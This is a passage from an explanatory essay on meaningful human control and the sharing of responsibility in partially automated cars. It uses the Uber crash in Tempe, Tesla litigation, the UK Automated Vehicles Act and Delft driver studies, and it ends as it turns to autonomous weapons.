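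A companion study followed 29 volunteers in Volvos with Pilot Assist, a similar system, for four weeks each. According to IIHS, they ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when they drove without it. Software updates and a change in recruitment divided them into three groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that two groups became more distracted in the second half of the trial, while the third, which drove a lot on the roads where the system works best, was highly distracted from the start.

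*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS) reports that many cars with partial automation didn't adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road. A camera can check this more directly than a steering sensor, and IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that drivers may accept a camera that also works when they are driving without automation. If they keep it on because they want its help, using it comes closer to being their own commitment.

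Another approach is to overrule drivers less, through cooperative steering, which lets a driver make small corrections within her lane without switching the system off. IIHS reports in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that owners of cars with this feature were 40 to 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations most drivers would find tense. The survey covered 1,260 owners, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. However, it measured only what owners said they would do, and drivers who like to steer may choose these cars. Most owners also believed that their own car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. Mueller and colleagues note that many owners misunderstand lockouts too, including some whose cars have them.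 Drivers who don't know when their car will override them can't have knowingly accepted its overrides, even sensible ones.

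## Who is responsible when control is shared among driver, manufacturer and regulator?

When a partly automated car kills someone, the driver, the company that designed the car and the regulator that allowed it on the road all had some control over it, and each can blame the others. Philosophers have proposed competing ways of deciding who is responsible. These are easier to compare when applied to the same crash.

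On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise the car. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact and, 1.3 seconds before it, determined that the car needed to brake. Emergency braking was disabled, so the car didn't brake, and Uber had not designed the system to alert the operator. Vasquez was distracted and did nothing until the last second.

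The NTSB later found that the operator had been looking at her phone. It also found that the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and that its makers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The agency criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and Arizona for insufficient oversight of the tests.

### Users as a group

Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin propose holding the users of automated cars collectively responsible. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, explains that they reach this view by elimination. They don't want to hold manufacturers responsible, because that might discourage companies from developing a beneficial technology. They don't think individual users have a duty to step in, because crashes will be so rare that it would be unfair to expect constant attention. They also don't want to blame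 an individual for taking the risk of using such a car, because every user takes the same risk and only bad luck distinguishes the one whose car hits somebody. That leaves the users as a group, who create the risk together and can pay for it through a tax or compulsory insurance.

This works badly for the crash in Tempe. Calvert and colleagues, in their chapter on designing automated vehicles, cite a report that Uber's backup drivers had to take over about once a mile in March 2017, a year before the crash. Someone who has to intervene that often has good reason to watch the road. It is also unclear who the users were. Vasquez was an employee and Uber owned the fleet, so making "the users" pay would mean making Uber pay.

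Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal is more plausible for the cars they had in mind, which ordinary people own and don't have to supervise. But it deals only with the cost of a crash. Nyholm points out that it may leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody is a suitable target. A flat tax would also give a manufacturer little reason to fix its cars' brakes.

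### People as supervisors

Nyholm thinks the worry about responsibility gaps starts from a mistaken picture of machines that act on their own. He distinguishes several kinds of agency. A simple robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has a basic kind. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and some agents do so under the supervision of an authority who can stop them. A responsible agent can also understand criticism of its conduct and either defend that conduct or change it.

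Current automated cars are much more like supervised agents than responsible ones. Nyholm therefore treats driving in such a car as a collaboration in which people start, supervise and manage what the machine does. We should look for responsibility in that hierarchy, much as we would if one person worked under another's authority. He adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm can be responsible for the harm it does, precisely because she knew she couldn't predict what it would do.

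In Tempe, Vasquez supervised the car, and Uber managed both her and the car. On Nyholm's view, each therefore bears some responsibility. That seems right, but the view doesn't determine how much each bears, and it depends on the supervisor being able to supervise. Companies can also describe the same arrangement very differently. When a Google test car hit a bus in February 2016, Google admitted "some responsibility". After the fatal Tesla crash that May, Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their cars.

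### Whoever understood the system and her own role

Tracing requires a single person who understood both the car and her own responsibility for it. Vasquez knew that her job was to prevent a crash, but she may not have understood how hard it would be to keep watching on a familiar route. Uber's engineers knew that the car would neither brake in an emergency nor warn her, but they relied on her to compensate. They resemble Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's programmers, who left responsibility to the commanders.

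However, the tracing condition also covers people who don't realize they could be blamed but are in a position to. An engineer who disables the brakes and leaves everything to one tired operator can surely work out that people will blame him if she misses something. On this more demanding reading, tracing leads back to Uber's engineers and managers, even if they thought of safety as the operator's job.

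*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) argues that people are less blameworthy if they never had a fair opportunity to meet their obligations. Similarly, *Meaningful human control* proposes that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Vasquez could have braked if she had been looking, but she had no authority over the software or over Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two. She is therefore responsible for looking away, but hardly for the fact that so much depended on her attention.

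Mecacci and colleagues also consider pedestrians' obligations. In their model of a zebra crossing, the car gives priority to pedestrians as long as they respect the reasons of the people in cars, the designers and the road authority. A pedestrian who abuses the system loses that priority, but the car must still protect her because the road authority's concern for safety continues to apply. Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, so on this model she might have lost her priority, but that wouldn't have excused the collision. Mecacci and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians how to deal with automated traffic as part of sharing control more widely, though this asks a lot of people who never agreed to take part in a road test.

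### Four responsibility gaps

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that automation can also create gaps in three other kinds of responsibility. The last column of the table below applies all four gaps to the Tempe crash.

| Gap | What is missing | Was it there in Tempe? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can legitimately blame for the harm | Probably not, since both Vasquez and Uber were at fault. |
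| Moral accountability | People's ability to make sense of what they and the system do, and explain it to one another | Partly. Vasquez could hardly have explained why the car drove on. |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain a system's behaviour, and their decisions about it, to the public | Probably. Arizona knew little about tests it had allowed. |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to meet one's obligations towards others | Yes, at Uber and perhaps in the state government. |

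The active responsibility gap can exist for years before anyone is hurt, whereas a culpability gap appears after something has gone wrong. Uber's managers, for instance, could have asked who would notice if an operator stopped watching. Similarly, Dutch driving examiners said that, for cars already on sale, nobody takes responsibility for making sure buyers understand the driver-assistance functions.

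According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the gaps have several causes. Some have existed as long as large organisations, where many people contribute to a result, while others are new, such as software that learns from data. Private companies may also take over public functions, and engineers may not know what their obligations are. Fixing one cause can therefore leave the others in place. More explainable software won't help an official who never asks for an explanation, and making an AI system a legal person, as some have suggested, would only create a party that can be sued.

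The list is useful, but it uses the word "gap" too loosely. An engineer who neglects an obligation because he isn't motivated to meet it is still responsible. Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in Matthias's original sense.

### Are there any responsibility gaps?

Some philosophers deny that even this gap exists, or that it matters. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risk fairly, rather than who is responsible for each death. Daniel Tigard has denied that technology creates a special responsibility gap.

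Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued more generally in 2023 that autonomous machines do not create responsibility gaps, in which blame is appropriate but there is nobody to blame. In their view, if everyone involved took proper care and the remaining risk was acceptable, nobody deserves blame for a harm the machine causes, just as nobody may deserve it when a well-tested medicine has a rare side effect. If someone did not take proper care, we can blame that person indirectly, whether she is a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator.

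They think the real problem is the control gap that Baum and colleagues also want to close. When a machine poses a morally unacceptable risk, its causal control over what happens falls short of the guidance control it should emulate.

Responsibility gaps and control gaps need different solutions. A company can close a responsibility gap by making an employee sign a form accepting responsibility, if she has enough understanding and control for blame to be fair. To close a control gap, it has to make the system safer. Even if Vasquez deserves blame for the Tempe crash, the car couldn't brake in an emergency, and it would have been just as dangerous the next evening with another operator. The control gap also existed on all the earlier evenings, when nobody was hurt and there was nobody to blame.

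Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are convincing about blame, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and regulators who set the limit too high may be to blame themselves. Sparrow would also object that, at least in war, a safe machine isn't enough if nobody answers for the people it kills. The argument also doesn't address the two accountability gaps, because the victim of a blameless accident may still want to know why it happened and there may be nobody who can tell her.

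Writers also use "control gap" in different ways. Calvert and colleagues look at whether any person has the capacities that control requires, while Hindriks and Veluwenkamp look at how risky the machine is. A very safe driverless car that nobody understands could have a gap in the first sense but not the second.

### Scoring a driver, an engineer and a regulator

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a table for estimating how well a system meets the tracing condition. Assessors score each person on four aspects, using a six-point scale (taken here to run from 0 to 5). They take the highest score for each aspect, and the lowest of those four scores is the result.

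The scores below are invented for Tempe and only illustrate the method.

| Aspect | Operator | Engineer | Regulator | Highest | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Exerts operational control | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B. Is involved as a human agent | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C. Understands the system and can use it | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| D. Understands her own moral responsibility | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

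The operator scores 4 on row A because she could have steered or braked at any moment, although the software was driving. The engineer influenced the steering only through code he had written earlier, and the regulator did not influence it.

The operator scores 5 on row B because she was in the car throughout. The engineer's involvement was mostly over, and the regulator had only allowed the tests. The running score stays at 4 because a high score can't make up for a lower one in a row above it.

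Row C covers practical ability as well as knowledge. The operator could drive, but would have found it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happened. The engineer knew exactly what the car would not do, so he scores highest.

In row D, the operator knew that people would hold her responsible. The engineer thought safety on the road was the operator's job, and the regulator thought it was the company's.

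The result is 4 out of 5, which seems too high for a car that has just killed someone. It combines the engineer's high score for understanding the system with the operator's high score for understanding their responsibility, but tracing requires the same person to have both. Assessors could avoid this problem by first taking the lower of C and D for each person, which gives 2 for the operator, 2 for the engineer and 1 for the regulator. The highest of these is 2, a much more believable result.

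Row A is also a problem for driverless cars. Nobody has operational control of one while it is driving, so every human would score 0 on that row, making the result 0 too. But according to the theory, people can be in control without operating anything. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report an example of a car that either a person or the software could drive. Its running scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, and the first two belonged to the automated system, although their rule counts only human agents. If the machine's score counts on row A, driverless cars can pass, but the row no longer measures human control.

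The table still helps designers find weaknesses. In that example, the score falls at row C, which suggests that they should work on what people understand before they improve the steering. Assessors also have to name actual people instead of vaguely assuring the public that "humans remain in control". But the table can't be used to divide the blame. Only the highest score counts, so a second careless engineer doesn't change the result. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the theory doesn't settle how much control a person needs to be responsible, or how much responsibility she then has. The scores are also subjective and cover only tracing.

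### Three accidents and nine principles

Calvert and colleagues applied both conditions to the Tempe crash, the 2016 Tesla crash and a May 2018 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car. The Tesla's driver had minor injuries. In all three cases, the automated system had operational control, but in theory the driver could take over at any time, so somebody always seemed to be in charge.

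Calvert and colleagues conclude that none of the cars was under meaningful human control. The cars failed the tracking condition because they didn't brake or swerve suitably, even though people had obvious moral and legal reasons for them to do so. The drivers failed the tracing condition because, given the research on monitoring, they probably couldn't do what the system demanded or realise that they couldn't. The designers knew the limits of their cars, but manufacturers used disclaimers to protect themselves, which Calvert and colleagues take as a sign that designers did not fully recognise their responsibility. They add that the authorities who approve vehicles may also be candidates for tracing.

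It is doubtful that a disclaimer shows a company doesn't understand its responsibility. A company that pays lawyers to write one evidently expects people to blame it, so it may understand its responsibility but refuse to accept it. Being in a position to understand it is enough for tracing. If so, tracing would succeed for the designers, and they would be at fault for what they did with their knowledge.

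Calvert and colleagues also relied on early reports. They write that the Uber system classified Herzberg as an anomaly and ignored her, which doesn't match the NTSB's later findings. For the police car crash, they had only media accounts. Three well-known accidents can't show how often such failures occur. They base their wider claim about Levels 1 to 3 on the similar way these cars divide the work between driver and machine, which is a reasonable ground for suspecting a common weakness.

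Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, turns from diagnosing failures to preventing them. He derives nine principles from work on weapons, cars and healthcare, and from related ideas about oversight and design:

- Distinguish proximal influences on a system, such as its user, from distal ones, such as its designers and regulators.
- Satisfy the tracing condition.
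- Satisfy the tracking condition, and let people contest how well the system does so.
- Consider the whole system and how its parts interact.
- Use meaningful human control both to design systems and to evaluate them in use.
- Keep improving the system, through experience on the road and through deliberate changes by designers or regulators.
- Involve a broad range of stakeholders.
- Make clear who does what when people and machines share control.
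- Build in redundancy, so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster.

Calvert notes that the last principle is new to the theory, and it applies to Tempe. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off while Uber's system was driving. Only one operator was in the car, so a single lapse of attention was enough for a crash. Uber later changed both arrangements, which is the kind of deliberate improvement Calvert has in mind.

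The principles give designers and regulators tasks to do before a crash, so they mostly address active responsibility. They include no standard for how much redundancy is enough and no rule for whose view prevails when stakeholders disagree. Tracking and tracing are themselves among the principles, so anyone who found those two hard to apply will need further guidance.

### How the law has divided the burden

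Courts ask narrower questions about responsibility than philosophers do. A criminal court decides whether the accused committed an offence, and a civil court decides who must pay, so neither has to identify everyone who behaved badly. Three outcomes show how differently the law can treat people who share control of a car.

In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Herzberg's death. Vasquez was the only person to face charges. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Because of her plea, no trial jury weighed her conduct against the company's.

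The case against Vasquez rested on her standing duty to watch the road, which is why it mattered that she was looking at her phone. She would have had that duty even if she had never resolved to watch, so the law wasn't enforcing a distal intention of hers. Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone blamed for something they had little ability to control. This seems partly true of Vasquez, who could have put the phone away but couldn't have given the car working emergency brakes.

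*Benavides v. Tesla* had a very different outcome. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, with his foot on the accelerator. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, and that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

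In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, nearly three-quarters of the total award. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the figures may not be final.

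McGee's share of the blame is based on what he did at that moment and his duty to watch the road, and Tesla's on its design choices and warnings. The plaintiffs argued, for instance, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can share the blame even when the driver makes an obvious mistake. In a similar crash, another jury could hear different evidence and assign Tesla more or less than a third.

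The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle part of this question in advance. If the government authorises a car as self-driving, a company, usually the manufacturer, must take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the self-driving feature is on. She must still be fit to drive, and she loses the immunity if she doesn't take over in time after a proper request from the car. She also remains responsible for things like insurance. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

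The Act largely removes the constant duty to watch. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act therefore wouldn't have protected Vasquez, whose job was to monitor the car and intervene, and it doesn't protect drivers of Level 2 cars. Those drivers are still responsible, though the Act restricts marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it doesn't.

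| | Driver's act at the moment | Standing duty to watch | Maker's design choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of Vasquez | It mattered as a breach of her duty. | This was the main basis. | They led to no criminal charge. |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | It supported most of McGee's share. | It also counted against McGee. | They supported Tesla's share, along with its warnings. |
| Automated Vehicles Act | It usually doesn't matter while the feature is on. | The user has none until the car asks her to take over. | The authorised company answers for how the car drives. |

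No regulator had to pay or was punished in either American case, although the NTSB criticised Arizona's oversight. There may be good reasons for this, since officials who feared being sued over every permit might grant none. But the public then has to hold regulators responsible in other ways, such as through inquiries and elections. These work only if officials can explain why they approved a system, which is what public accountability requires.

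Legal liability can also exist without moral blame. Under an earlier British law from 2018, an insurer must compensate people injured by an automated car that is driving itself, even though the insurer is not to blame, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A manufacturer may also write a contract that makes the driver liable, but if the contract requires constant attention that few people can give, it shifts the cost to the driver without making her more blameworthy.

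A person can also be morally to blame without being liable. Imagine a user-in-charge who looks up and sees that her car hasn't detected a child in the road. The car doesn't signal her to take over. She has time to brake but chooses not to. The Act would probably protect her from prosecution for how the car drove, but the child's parents would be right to blame her.

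## What do studies of drivers and experts show?

Investigators usually examine control after a crash, when it is hard to know what the driver felt or intended. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to measure tracking and tracing through simulator experiments, interviews with drivers and experts, and methods for expressing human reasons as numbers. Their studies share several authors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

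### Sharing the wheel or taking it back

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and car. In the study, 24 people aged 23 to 36 drove in a simulator with a virtual reality headset and a force-feedback steering wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. A driver who turns the wheel with more than a slight force takes over completely, and the automation gradually returns once she has applied less force than that for over a second.

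Each person made one trip with manual steering and four in each automated mode, and each trip lasted about 103 seconds. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour on a two-way country road, and the drivers could not control its speed. They had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. On every automated trip, the car headed for a motorcycle without warning, as if it had not detected it, and the driver had to steer away to prevent a crash.

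After each automated trip, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered safety, trust, and whether drivers had enough control, felt responsible, understood the car, felt that it understood them, and felt that they were working together. Most were based on properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed for systems under meaningful human control. For example, people and machines should have compatible pictures of each other and their surroundings, and people should have the ability and authority to control the outcome.

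The drivers behaved differently in the two modes.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Size of difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Strongest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, jerkiness and deviation from the planned path | No clear difference | 0.10 or less |

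The researchers detected reactions and takeovers differently in the two modes, which may explain part of those two differences. Drivers also rated shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. Responsibility ratings were fairly high in both modes and did not differ clearly.

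### Feeling in control

The researchers predicted 15 links between drivers' ratings and their behaviour, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. A second link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, as slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. If none of the 15 links were real and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one significant result. Only the first link remains significant after correcting for the number of tests.

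Even the confirmed link isn't evidence that the car tracked anyone's reasons, because the car was following a recorded path with fixed settings and couldn't adapt to what a driver intended. The researchers acknowledge that a well-tuned steering wheel can make people feel that the car understands them when it doesn't. A manufacturer could therefore improve its questionnaire scores without improving tracking.

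Drivers' slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control, but this link may be a coincidence. If it is real, drivers who felt in control may have become complacent. The researchers doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. But their analysis already accounted for the difference between modes, so complacency could still explain differences between trips in the same mode. The researchers also suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which may feel more like control.

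The responsibility ratings have a similar limitation. The researchers told participants before the drive that they had to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, so the high ratings suggest that people readily accept a responsibility they have been given. Tracing requires this acceptance, but it also requires that a driver understand the car and be able to do what driving it requires, which the ratings don't show.

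The drivers' written comments suggest that this sense of responsibility also depends on the situation. One driver felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force them into certain moves, and another felt less responsible after letting go of the wheel in traded control. Dangerous manoeuvres and distrust of the car made some drivers feel more responsible.

### Experts on overtaking a cyclist

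In the simulator, nobody had a good reason to hit the motorcyclist. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) studied a case where it is less obvious what the car should do in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, most of them in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. They first asked the experts what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre.

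The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason. Five were about the law, fairness, the environment, social legitimacy and local customs. Another five were about safety, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance and interaction with other road users. The last three were about keeping constant watch on the surroundings, giving drivers enough warning before returning control to them, and not relying on drivers to stay alert.

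Many of these reasons appeared at more than one level of the proximity scale. Experts described following the law as a duty to society (normative level), as driving predictably (tactical level), and as recording red-light violations (operational level). A designer therefore can't place a reason on the scale just by knowing that it concerns the law.

The experts then watched a video of an automated car approaching a cyclist who was riding at half the car's speed. The passenger would be on time for an important meeting only if the car kept its speed. The opposite lane was empty, but a double yellow line prohibited crossing into it, and no safe passing zone was visible.

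Those who expected the car to stay behind mostly mentioned the law and safety. Five expected the driver to take control and overtake. Only one, a specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said outright that the car *should* stay behind. Several thought it should overtake even if this broke the law. They worried that staying behind would disrupt traffic, frustrate passengers or make the cyclist uncomfortable at being followed so closely.

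Suryana and colleagues infer from these answers that safety comes first and that obeying the law is the default. In their framework, a car may break a traffic rule for efficiency, comfort or the environment, but only if safety is fully maintained.

This order is the researchers' interpretation, since they analysed only the experts' predictions and explanations of what would happen. They also asked the experts to rank the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and road policymakers, but left those answers for later work.

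Law and safety are also less distinct than they appear in the ranking. According to the description, the line is there for safety. An expert may judge from the video that overtaking is safe, but the line is meant to protect people from traffic that the driver can't see yet. If the car treats the rule as just one convenience to weigh against others, it may ignore this information about danger.

Still, the experts' answers count against using Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules in this case. A traffic law is more distal than the passenger's plan to reach the meeting, so their procedure would keep the car behind the cyclist. Most of the experts who said what the car should do disagreed, though they could be wrong, perhaps because they also get impatient behind cyclists.

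The researchers say that they follow Veluwenkamp in studying considerations that justify an action, but they collected experts' statements. The prediction that a late passenger will grab the wheel identifies a reason that would motivate the passenger, which may not be a good reason. The researchers do separate what experts expect the car to do from what experts think it should do. But someone still has to judge whether the reasons given in either case are good, especially since experts cited safety both for staying behind and for overtaking.

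### Turning reasons into numbers

A car can't use a list of reasons until someone specifies how those reasons affect its choice of path. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), translates reasons into a form that software can use. A supervisory layer then evaluates possible paths alongside the car's existing planning and control software, so engineers don't need to design a new controller. The method scores each path against people's reasons, combines the scores for each person and across people, applies a function that balances their interests, and selects a path.

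The example below applies these steps to the cyclist case. The scores and formulas are invented and much simpler than a real car would need. The passenger wants to arrive on time and travel comfortably, the cyclist wants a safe distance, and the road authority wants everyone to stay in their lane. A path scores 0 if it doesn't serve a person's reasons at all and 1 if it serves them fully.

The passenger has two reasons, so the first step is to combine them. Suppose punctuality counts for three-quarters of the passenger's score and comfort for one-quarter. Staying behind scores 0.1 for punctuality and 0.5 for comfort:

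0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2

All three ways of passing score 0.9 for both reasons, so the passenger's combined score for each of them is also 0.9.

Next, the formula averages the three people's scores and subtracts half the gap between the highest and lowest, to avoid paths that serve one person by disadvantaging another.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Road authority | Average | Half the gap | Result |
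|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Pass within the lane | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Pass in the opposite lane | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Pass partly over the line | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

On the average alone, the car would stay behind. With the adjustment for balance, it passes partly over the line.

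We can check whether the car tracks the passenger's reason to be punctual by removing that reason. If the meeting is cancelled and only comfort matters, the passenger's score for staying behind rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The average for that path becomes 0.80, and subtracting half the gap, now 0.25, gives 0.55. The car now stays behind, so its behaviour varies with the passenger's reason, as tracking requires, but it would respond the same way if the passenger were hurrying to do something terrible.

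The result also depends on how much weight each person gets. If the meeting is still on but the road authority counts twice in the average, staying behind scores about 0.38, compared with 0.35 for passing partly over the line, so the car stays behind and obeys the law. Whoever chooses the weights therefore decides whether the car crosses the line. The calculation makes this decision easier to inspect but doesn't justify it.

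An average also lets a gain in punctuality compensate for danger to the cyclist. Designers could put safety first, as the experts wanted, by requiring a minimum score for the cyclist before comparing the paths. If they set the minimum at 0.8, the car can no longer pass the cyclist by driving partly over the line, so it stays behind. Someone then has to decide whether 0.8 is safe enough.

### What Tesla drivers reported

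In an earlier study, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues compared tracking with how safe drivers felt in real cars. They analysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Full Self-Driving Beta, a trial version of Tesla software that still needed constant supervision. They searched the transcripts for comments about tasks such as braking that appeared near words such as "safe" or "trust", then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to expect.

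Adding up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane gives these totals.

| How the driver felt | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not track them |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Lacking trust | 1 | 9 |

In every case where drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to track their reasons. It had also failed to do so in almost a quarter of the cases where they felt safe. One driver felt safe despite sudden braking, partly because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could override the car.

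Another driver said that the car had moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons. Yet if the driver wanted to arrive sooner, the unexpected lane change served that plan. The study looked only at drivers' tactical and operational reasons, so it could record a failure at that level when the car was serving a more distal aim.

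The close match between feeling unsafe and poor tracking may also result from the method. The researchers could count a driver's complaint that the car braked badly as evidence both that she felt unsafe and that the car had failed to track her reasons. They had no recordings of the car's behaviour to check her account against.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used the same interviews to examine whether four safety features worked as Tesla described and whether drivers felt safe with them. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80 per cent of the cases drivers described. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Drivers praised them for preventing crashes but also reported that the car braked for no reason or missed debris on the road.

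Drivers never felt positive about a feature when it failed to work as Tesla described, but they sometimes disliked features that worked as described. One driver complained of warnings about turning cars about 200 metres ahead, and another felt unsafe because the car passed too close to parked vehicles. A car can therefore meet the expectations of its manufacturer, who is further removed from the driving, without meeting those of the driver.

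Driving automation can also work so well that the driver stops checking it. One driver trusted the car to stay in its lane and so paid less attention to its position. Suryana and colleagues treated this as successful tracking, which seems right for lane keeping itself. But the driver of a Level 2 car still has to notice when lane keeping fails.

To assess tracing, the researchers treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. They based their criteria on Tesla's instructions to stay alert, keep both hands on the wheel, be ready to intervene and remain responsible for the car. They found that drivers followed these instructions inconsistently and that tracing also varied with drivers' confidence and whether they used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta.

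These criteria mostly measure whether drivers follow Tesla's rules. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without understanding what the car may miss. The theory also allows an engineer to satisfy the tracing condition, so a driver's bad habits can't establish that nobody satisfies it. The sample was also atypical, since the researchers recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had selected trial software users partly by their safety scores.

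Suryana concludes from the later work as a whole that recorded behaviour can capture some aspects of tracking in particular events but can't establish tracing. This makes sense because steering data don't show what anyone understood. One of the propositions for debate accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Some of the simulator drivers' comments fit this. But if a car has to seem dangerous for its driver to feel responsible, perhaps it shouldn't be designed to depend on that feeling.

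### Intentions over a longer drive

The steering forces in the simulator mostly provide evidence about proximal intentions, since they show when a driver is trying to do something different from what the car is doing. Most of the Tesla drivers' comments about braking and changing lanes also concern immediate actions. The passenger's meeting in the cyclist case involves a distal intention, and so does the Tesla driver's story about the faster lane, if the driver planned to arrive sooner.

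The car made the mistake on every automated trip in the simulator, so the study couldn't show whether a car would serve a driver's distal intention when her proximal one was mistaken, as Lucy's was in the fog. The researchers suggest that future experiments include situations in which the automation does better than the driver, for instance by detecting a vehicle in her blind spot.

They also did not test whether drivers could keep to a standing aim. The driving took up only about 14 minutes of the 90-minute session, in short trips separated by questionnaires. The car also failed on every automated trip, so drivers had good reason to expect another failure. The vigilance experiments suggest that it is harder to keep watching a machine that has worked well for a long time.

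The Tesla interviews covered longer experience, but interviewers asked drivers whether they were *typically* attentive and ready to intervene. A driver who answers "no" may have resolved to watch the road and failed, or may never have meant to. To separate these cases, researchers could ask drivers before a trip what they intend to do, record their attention over several weeks, and ask soon after each lapse whether they still had that intention. They would also need to ask what had changed, in case the driver had a good reason to stop watching.

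## Can intentions formed in advance keep a system under control once it is released?

A driver in a partly automated car can still grab the wheel, so she can form a proximal intention about what the car does next. Nobody can do that with a weapon that its operators can't recall, and few people will do it with a software agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If people control such systems at all, they do so through distal intentions formed before the systems began to act.

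Control then depends heavily on the step from a distal intention to a particular act. A driver anchors her plan in the situation she sees, but once a system is on its own, its sensors and software do this instead. Nobody is there to check whether the objects it identifies as "enemy tanks" are the ones the commander had in mind.

### Limits of place, time and target

Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful human control over weapons that are "off the loop", meaning that nobody can guide or override them after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the firing loop, in which the weapon carries them out. In his view, control depends on the policy loop.

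One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or heavy farm machinery. People can limit what such a weapon does in several ways:

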